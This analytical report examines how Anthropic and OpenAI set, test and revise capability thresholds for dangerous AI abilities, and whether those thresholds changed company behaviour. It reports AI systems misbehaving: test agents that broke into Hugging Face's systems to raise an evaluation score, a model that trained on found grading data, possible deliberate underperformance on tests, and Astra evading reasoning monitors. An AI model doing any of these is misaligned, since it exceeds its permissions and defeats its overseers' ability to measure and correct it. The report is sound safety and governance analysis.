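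Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to defensive security work by partner organisations that maintain important software, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in other people's code. The policy has no threshold for that ability and, according to a footnote in the system card, did not require the restriction. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the system card appeared, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems.

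### When the safeguards are already in place

Anthropic could leave open whether the model had crossed the threshold because the answer would not have changed the biological safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic calls this question "less load-bearing" when the protections that keep the risk low are already in place, and says it may then analyse the question in less detail. Earlier versions of its policy required it to determine which level of safeguards each model needed. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now puts more weight on the overall risk.

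The arithmetic of action thresholds supports this. In the earlier example, safeguards that prevented 50 units of harm and cost 1 gave an action threshold of 2%. Suppose most of that cost goes into building the filters, and extending them to another model costs only 0.1. The action threshold falls to 0.1/50, or 0.2%, which is below the 0.65% chance of danger that remained after a negative result on the better test. The company should keep the filters on regardless of the test result, so a dispute about which side of the line the model is on doesn't affect that choice.

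A later case fits the pattern. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged outright that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It released the general-access version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable model.

Existing safeguards such as filters also block people with legitimate purposes, though, as Anthropic acknowledged of the filters it uses against cyberattacks, so the action threshold never falls quite to zero. Safeguards that are sufficient for a model just past the capability threshold may also be too weak for one far beyond it. A company that stops trying to determine whether a model has crossed that threshold therefore still needs to know how capable the model is, and most of the company's discretion shifts to judging whether the safeguards are sufficient.

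Crossing the threshold for novel weapons would still commit Anthropic to extend its protections to a wider range of requests, and to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting them. In April, the company found that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold because its open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment were weak. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

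## Can the tests show which side of the line a model is on?

Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, even when the company knows in detail what the model does well and badly. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, which has published its doubts at unusual length, so they show how the uncertainty arises but not how common it is across the industry.

### When a model passes every quick test

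In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model past the threshold should be able to pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails is probably below it. A rule-in test is harder, and a model that passes may well have crossed the threshold. On two long virology tasks, for instance, a score below 50% helps rule out that a model has crossed the threshold for known weapons, a score above 80% counts as evidence that it has, and a score in between calls for more testing. If a model passes a rule-out test, Anthropic can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe, though the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

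A test that every new model passes is saturated. It has no value for a decision, in the sense of the earlier arithmetic, because harmless and dangerous models get the same result. Opus 4.6 reached the line on all of Anthropic's tests for known weapons except the one on evading the screening of DNA orders. The next threshold up in the policy then in force concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic's automated tests for it were also "largely saturated".

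Sometimes nobody knows what score should count as a pass. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a set of unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a sample of them, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the test. Anthropic would expect a model that did badly to be no help in designing a new weapon, but it could not say what score would be worrying. Other tests turn out to be unreliable. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to pass the lower bound on all six tasks in a computational biology set. By April, Anthropic had stopped using these tasks because of new concerns about how they were specified and scored.

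On 24 February, Anthropic described the situation as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its uncertainty left it with "a weak external case".

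As models improve, the same doubt arises at a higher threshold. Claude Mythos 5.1 is past the threshold for known weapons, but it is unclear how much current models help skilled researchers with more dangerous work. In a 2026 threat report covered by the radio station WDBO, Anthropic described its 2025 models as well below the higher threshold, but wrote that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain". In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the outside group MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests at this level and run larger trials with people.

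### Trials with people take too long

A laboratory trial is a closer test of whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic supported an extensive one but reported that the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. It did not name the trial, but it probably meant one by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had published its results six days earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI developers, helped fund that trial, and the researchers thank four Anthropic employees for their help.

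*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the companies' misuse filters. Participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

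The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers used a harmless virus and did not connect the steps.

The main outcome was how many people completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

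The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase how often novices completed complex procedures.

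Better use of the models might have changed this result. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used AI more did no better in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

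AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on written and coding tasks, and found that access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, novices with AI averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without it and about 0.22 for experts. In Active Site's laboratory, however, the AI group finished the main sequence no more often than the group without AI. A company's conclusion about whether a model had crossed the threshold could therefore depend on which kind of test it used.

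The laboratory results were also out of date. The trial began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models including o3. The trial added GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time Hong and colleagues published, developers had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview seven weeks later.

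Such a delay matters more when a study finds that a 2025 model gave little or no help, because a better model may still have crossed the threshold. If AI had clearly helped novices in 2025, newer models would presumably help them at least as much, so late evidence can still show that current models have crossed a threshold.

### Asking the staff

Under the policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. On one, it sped up a piece of code 427-fold, well beyond the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. But these tests did not measure whether the model could decide what is worth doing or keep a vague project going for weeks, which are also part of a researcher's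 job.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months of improvements to the surrounding software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five in the last two groups and reported that all of them had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Its summary of the evidence gives the result as 0 out of 16. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects this slightly, because one of the five never directly answered the question.

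It makes sense to ask a company's own researchers because they know its work and have used the model. Anthropic also included people who were not heavy users, in case heavy users' work was unusually easy to automate. But it followed up only on answers suggesting that the model had crossed the threshold. If some of the other eleven people had also misunderstood the threshold, nobody would have found out. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw a clear potential for "groupthink and professional/social pressure".

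The 50% cutoff is a bigger problem, because a respondent who put the probability at 40% would have been counted the same as one who put it at 1%. All 16 respondents could have thought there was a substantial chance that the model had reached the threshold, and the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

Anthropic acknowledged that this evidence was weak. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described itself as in a "gray zone". Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic explains that it did not want its compliance with the policy to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" like this one.

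Anthropic relied on judgment even more with Mythos Preview in April. By then, the policy defined the threshold partly as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic tried to measure that pace by combining its models' scores on many benchmarks into one index and comparing the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts placed the break between the two periods, and most of that range is above 2.

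Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it did not think AI had caused the acceleration. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the main advances, who said that AI had not helped them much, but it could not publish the details. It also argued that the trend reflected the work of earlier models, while the threshold concerned what Mythos Preview would do next. Both arguments are reasonable, but outsiders can check only the second.

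Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of further work. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. It reached its verdict mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The official responsible for the policy made that judgment after talking to employees and watching their work.

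### Scores that are too low or too high

Even a clear score may misrepresent what a model can do. Opus 4.6 achieved its 427-fold speedup with experimental software around it. With Anthropic's standard tools it managed only 190-fold, below the 300-fold line, so whether it crossed the line depended on the software the evaluators gave it. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once. It retested Opus 4.6, and the new scores did not change its earlier determinations.

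Scores can also be too high. Test answers may appear online and enter a model's training data, so the model can reproduce them without solving the problems. Anthropic tries to remove such material but concedes that this is "not an exact science". In one forecasting test, Mythos Preview found the grading data and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic noticed and excluded the result. Models can also detect that they are being tested and might deliberately underperform, which would make their scores too low.

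### Two rules for doubtful cases

A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold still has to decide how to treat the model. It can follow a precautionary rule and treat the model as over the threshold unless the company can rule that out, or follow a permissive rule and treat the model as under the threshold until someone shows otherwise.

Anthropic applied the precautionary rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Graders gave the control group, who had only the internet, an average of 25%, and those with Opus 4 an average of 63%, plus or minus 13 points. The second average was 2.53 times the first, so on the measured result alone, Opus 4 had not reached Anthropic's line of 2.8 times. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures.

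The margin of error explains why Anthropic did not accept the measured ratio as conclusive. Assuming the control group's score is exact, Opus 4's true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0, which includes 2.8. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, so its ratio was at most about 2.1. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards and left Sonnet 4 with the weaker ones. It later called the choice for Opus 4 "a precautionary decision", made because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

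The right rule depends on the stakes. By the earlier formula, waiting until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous is correct only if B, the net benefit of safeguards on a dangerous model, equals C, the net harm of safeguards on a harmless one. That is hard to believe when the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

The question in Anthropic's staff survey set the line at 50%. Mowshowitz objects that a 10% chance of having crossed should be enough to treat a model as over the threshold, and that a company has to rule the threshold out, "not deem it unlikely". A 10% line is right if treating a model as under the threshold when it has crossed does nine times as much harm as treating it as over when it hasn't. Companies that promise to rule out a threshold seldom specify what probability would be low enough, so two people could both endorse the precautionary rule and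 still disagree about most of the difficult cases.

Both rules also work badly with the available tests. Once models score near the maximum on the quick tests, a company following the precautionary rule will treat every new model as over the threshold, including some that are harmless. That may be acceptable if the safeguards impose little burden, but the threshold then no longer distinguishes one model from another. A company following the permissive rule has to wait for proof that a model is over the threshold, which may take a laboratory trial, and the public has the model in the meantime. Active Site's trial took eight months from its first session to publication, and would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success.

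Anthropic was less cautious about the next weapons threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.6 did not reach that threshold, partly because experts using the model wrote slightly worse protocols than experts using its predecessor. Anthropic admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty" and did not apply stronger safeguards. It had left the safeguards for that level largely undefined, and later that month it wrote that the robust measures it had planned for higher levels might be impossible without help from others.

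The formula offers a legitimate explanation for Anthropic's conduct. A higher C raises the threshold for action, so a company should tolerate more doubt. But a company is also more likely to find the evidence reassuring when the alternative is expensive or impossible, and Anthropic's conduct would look the same under either explanation.

### How doubt makes cover possible

If the evidence could place a model on either side of the threshold, whoever makes the determination has to choose, and a launch date or the cost of safeguards could influence that choice. The public sees a formal determination, often with a number attached, and may mistake the choice for a measurement.

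A model's result can depend on where the developer sets the benchmark, as the trial in which biologists wrote virus protocols shows. Anthropic originally considered an average below 4.5 critical failures an important sign of growing ability. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users missed both benchmarks. But Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 in April would have met the old benchmark and missed the new one. The experts may well have been right, but a reader who saw only that Mythos Preview missed its benchmark would not know that the result depended on the revision.

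The survey had a similar effect. The summary said that none of 16 experts thought the model had crossed the threshold, but readers had to turn to a later page to learn that five had first answered differently. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considered reliance on the survey "totally against the spirit of the original RSP" and thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development temporarily. However, critics could attack the survey only because Anthropic published the original answers, so the survey did not protect the company very well.

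A rough test can still be useful if it prompts a company to prepare. Starting work on a safeguard takes less work than fully deploying it, so a smaller chance of danger is enough to justify it. Anthropic's tests could not show that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, but they did show which of two models needed stronger filters. OpenAI also didn't need proof that a threshold had been crossed to pause in August, when it could not rule out a Critical capability.

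Anthropic went further with its AI research threshold. A model that crossed it would have required level 3 security, which was already in place, and a report explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing this report for every model more capable than that one, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic could therefore not avoid the report by finding that a model was below the threshold.

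This was easy to promise because a report takes little work. If crossing a threshold meant months of delay, a company would have much more to gain from a finding that its model had not crossed it, and would be less likely to agree in advance to treat every doubtful model as if it had.

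## Have thresholds changed what companies did?

Capability thresholds have led companies to build stronger safeguards, and one threshold probably delayed a release by days or weeks. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and no threshold permanently stopped a release in any of them. Anthropic did withhold a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, but its policy did not require the company to do so.

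A safeguard or a delay is evidence that a threshold changed what a company did only if the company probably would not have chosen it without the threshold. Companies have other reasons to be careful, including bad publicity, pressure from governments and their own security breaches.

### Filters for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although its tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold for known weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for level 2 safeguards, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic had therefore already decided to apply level 3 safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the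 safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice with them.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitored conversations with Opus 4 in real time and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences on a whole subject. It reasoned that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that worked only once would not help much.

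Anthropic also ran slower but more accurate monitoring after the fact, hired firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit and would be easier to catch.

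Anthropic said the classifiers added "moderate compute overhead" and expected them to block some legitimate requests. The evidence that they worked came mostly from earlier versions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat because they were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms.

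Anthropic also decided for itself how strong its safeguards had to be. Its policy required them to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which it interpreted as putting significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm. It rejected stricter interpretations, partly because it judged that the added protection would not justify the burden.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, thinks the company would not have built all this without a threshold. In Karnofsky's account, researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks, but the policy mattered even more for coordination. Engineers had to connect the filters to the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff had to handle complaints, judge requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners who offered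 Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky expects that without a public goal that the leadership supported, only some teams would have worked on the problem, and the filters would have been weak as a result.

The effect seems to have lasted after the launch. When staff later proposed an exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update of its safeguards report.

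Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy, so he has an interest in its success. But he gave this account while arguing for loosening the policy, and it includes unflattering details. He is unsure whether the filters deserved so much effort, and worries that the focus on protecting weights drew attention away from routine security work.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with only the level 2 safeguards, which is evidence that does not depend on anyone's recollection. The company could have put the filters on both models if it had wanted them mainly for its reputation, so the threshold seems to have decided which model got the stronger protection.

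Anthropic called its decision to apply level 3 safeguards to Opus 4 precautionary, but by then its policy left it little choice. The version in force allowed a release with level 2 safeguards only if the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Once Anthropic admitted that it could not rule out the need for level 3, it had to apply those safeguards or wait. It had started preparing them early enough to have them ready for the launch, so the threshold led to stronger safeguards without any obvious delay.

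### OpenAI's first High models

OpenAI also prepared before it was sure its models had reached a threshold. In June 2025, as they approached the High threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. It first treated a model as High in biology later that year, and first treated one as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics disputed whether OpenAI had met all of its own requirements for that release.

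Since February, OpenAI has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch. For GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of abuse, and it used automated attacks to find and block more universal jailbreaks.

It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway. A company that sells a coding assistant has good commercial reasons to stop criminals from using it to break into its customers' systems. There is also no comparison as close as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released together with stricter safeguards only on Opus 4.

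The High designation also had less effect inside the company. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI had built adequate protection but had not applied it to the agents that caused the harm. Its framework required sufficient safeguards before OpenAI released a High model, but these agents were running in a test.

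### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also extended automatic monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and testing, so that security staff could interrupt risky activity.

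OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and wrote far less text to do so. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

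Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It combined several previously unknown browser flaws into an attack that began when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the sandbox meant to contain such code and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra started with an ordinary user's access and gained full control.

These results are impressive, but they did not settle whether the model had reached the threshold. One way to reach it is to develop exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and the results OpenAI described on 1 September came from only a few. The company could have argued that a few systems are not many and continued testing. It made the stricter determination instead, which is some evidence that it was not using the vague wording as an excuse. But the determination was less of a burden on the company by then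 than it would have been in early August, because OpenAI had already judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The public could use it, but OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more people through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the US government was among the first to get access.

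The safeguards had improved considerably. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were other filters for requests the model didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face breach and planted tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

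However, one of OpenAI's safeguards had become less reliable. Its monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI regards the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one, and it released Astra.

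### The threshold or the breach?

OpenAI slowed down before it reached any conclusion about Astra. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attributed a pause in training to the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had no part. A week later, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical threshold for Astra.

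OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and the company's statement of 1 September are enough to separate most of the steps.

| What OpenAI did | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one | Immediately after the breach | Breach |
| Paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | After the breach | Breach |
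| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August, with some work still paused on 18 August | Threshold |
| Extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, beyond training and tests | From 7 August | Threshold |
| Held back its largest training run, meant for future versions of Astra | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August | Probably both |
| Limited access to advanced cybersecurity abilities | At release | Probably the threshold |

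The extra monitoring is the clearest effect of the threshold. OpenAI already required monitoring when models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above used tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. It attributes the additional requirement for Astra directly to the finding of 7 August. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The threshold's effect on the release date is less certain. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. Only the extra time could be due to the threshold. Astra came out 27 days after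 the August announcement, so the finding could have delayed it by about four weeks at most. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time to finish and test the model anyway. The hold on the largest training run does not add to the delay, because that run was for later versions.

OpenAI did not always distinguish the two causes in public. On 18 August, it described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026) and cited the two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". A company looks better if it planned to slow down than if a security breach forced it to, so it can use a threshold to deflect criticism of a delay as well as of a release.

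Without the threshold, OpenAI would probably still have paused training for two weeks and made its research systems more secure. It might have released Astra somewhat sooner, with less monitoring and looser limits on cybersecurity work. Without the breach, OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level would still have applied. But the company had never had to act on that promise, and the breach must have made it easier to persuade staff that an expensive pause was necessary.

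### Restrictions that no threshold required

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making it generally available.

Anthropic said that its policy, which has no threshold for cyberattack, did not require this. For novel biological and chemical weapons, which the policy does cover, the company expected the risk to remain low even if it made the model generally available, though it was quite uncertain.

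The contrast with Astra counts against the view that thresholds make companies cautious. OpenAI had a cyberattack threshold, found that Astra had crossed the highest level, and released it to the public within four weeks of the company's first warning. Anthropic kept its model from the public without having such a threshold. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had several more months to develop safeguards, and Astra's public version came with limits on advanced cybersecurity work. Still, Anthropic evidently did not need a threshold to hold back a model that worried it.

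Anthropic announced further restrictions on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), described several voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. The delay could last longer if progress was too slow.

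Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, in Amodei's words, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

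The reasoning behind the training delay resembles an if-then commitment, but Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard that Anthropic had recently decided to require, not to a model crossing a threshold. In February, the company had dropped its general promise to pause. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei now wants the law to impose something similar on every developer, by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if those models lack matching safeguards.

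A restriction that follows no written rule is hard to interpret. Amodei denied that any security incident had caused the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, which would be a large commitment if it were only for show. But Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was under growing criticism from safety advocates, and that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Fortune (2026) had observed in September that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to appear the most careful without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

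Outsiders also can't tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. A published threshold would let outsiders compare the delay with what the company had promised, though it would not show whether the schedule had changed.

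### What thresholds changed

The strongest evidence that thresholds changed what companies did concerns safeguards. Anthropic released two models together and added safeguards to one of them, based on where each stood relative to a threshold. OpenAI added costly monitoring on the day it found that it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Much of the benefit came from preparing early.

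Thresholds had less effect on timing, partly because companies prepared safeguards in advance. Opus 4 shows no sign of a delay, and Astra's was short. A short delay can mean that the threshold led the company to have safeguards ready in time, so it had no reason to postpone the launch further. It can also mean that the company accepted whatever safeguards it had when it wanted to launch. Anthropic and OpenAI both judged whether their own safeguards were sufficient, so an on-time release is weak evidence for either explanation.

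There is little sign that thresholds affected whether companies released their models. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August, it had already said that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But the threshold result still changed how OpenAI protected the model, and releasing a dangerous model with good safeguards can be the right decision, so the plan to release Astra doesn't show that the threshold served only to protect OpenAI. However, these cases involved safeguards that the companies could prepare within months or even weeks, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if a model crossed a threshold and adequate safeguards were years away.

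## What happens to a threshold when a model comes near it?

Companies have often changed their thresholds as models approached them, and most of the changes made a threshold harder to cross or made crossing it less burdensome. Companies that used thresholds to protect themselves would do this. Honest companies whose first thresholds were cautious guesses might too, because people tend to find the faults in a rule when they first have to apply it.

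The table lists the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. "Looser" means that fewer models would trigger the rule, or that the rule requires less of the company.

| Date and company | Old rule | New rule | How near the models were | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Signs of self-replication trigger level 3 safeguards | They trigger more testing and preparation | All models still at level 2 | Looser |
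| March 2025, Anthropic | Define each level's tests before building models at the level below | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Seven weeks before the first level 3 release | Looser |
| March 2025, Anthropic | No separate threshold for help to state weapons programmes | New threshold | Ten months before a model nearly saturated its automated tests | Stricter |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Release only if the score after safeguards is "medium" or below | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Approaching High in biology by June | Unclear |
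| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion has its own grades | Persuasion is outside the framework | Recent models graded "medium" | Looser |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Level 3 security excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | Eight days before level 3 took effect | Looser |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Threshold at automating an entry-level researcher's job | Threshold at fitting two years of AI progress into one | Anthropic could barely rule out the old threshold | Looser |
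| February 2026, Anthropic | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations | Upper thresholds possibly within two years | Looser |
| May 2026, Anthropic | Significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replacing scarce experts on weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | Mythos Preview met the old wording, read literally | Mixed |
| July 2026, Anthropic | Progress at double the pace expected without AI's help | Also double the fastest sustained pace seen without it | Measured pace already 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one | Looser |

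### Anthropic's early revisions

In October 2024 Anthropic changed its self-replication threshold from a trigger for level 3 safeguards to a checkpoint that leads only to further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, but no longer thought these abilities required level 3 safeguards.

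Before the same revision, Anthropic conducted a review and found several instances where it had not fully met its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In one field, it had not designed its tests to show the required buffer, a margin meant to keep a model below the threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold. The revision extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

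Anthropic had sensible reasons for both changes, since rushing tests makes them worse and nobody could yet say how large the buffer should be. Still, it responded to two shortfalls by loosening its own requirements. Other parts of the revision were stricter: Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, and it now had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds instead of relying on tests specified in advance.

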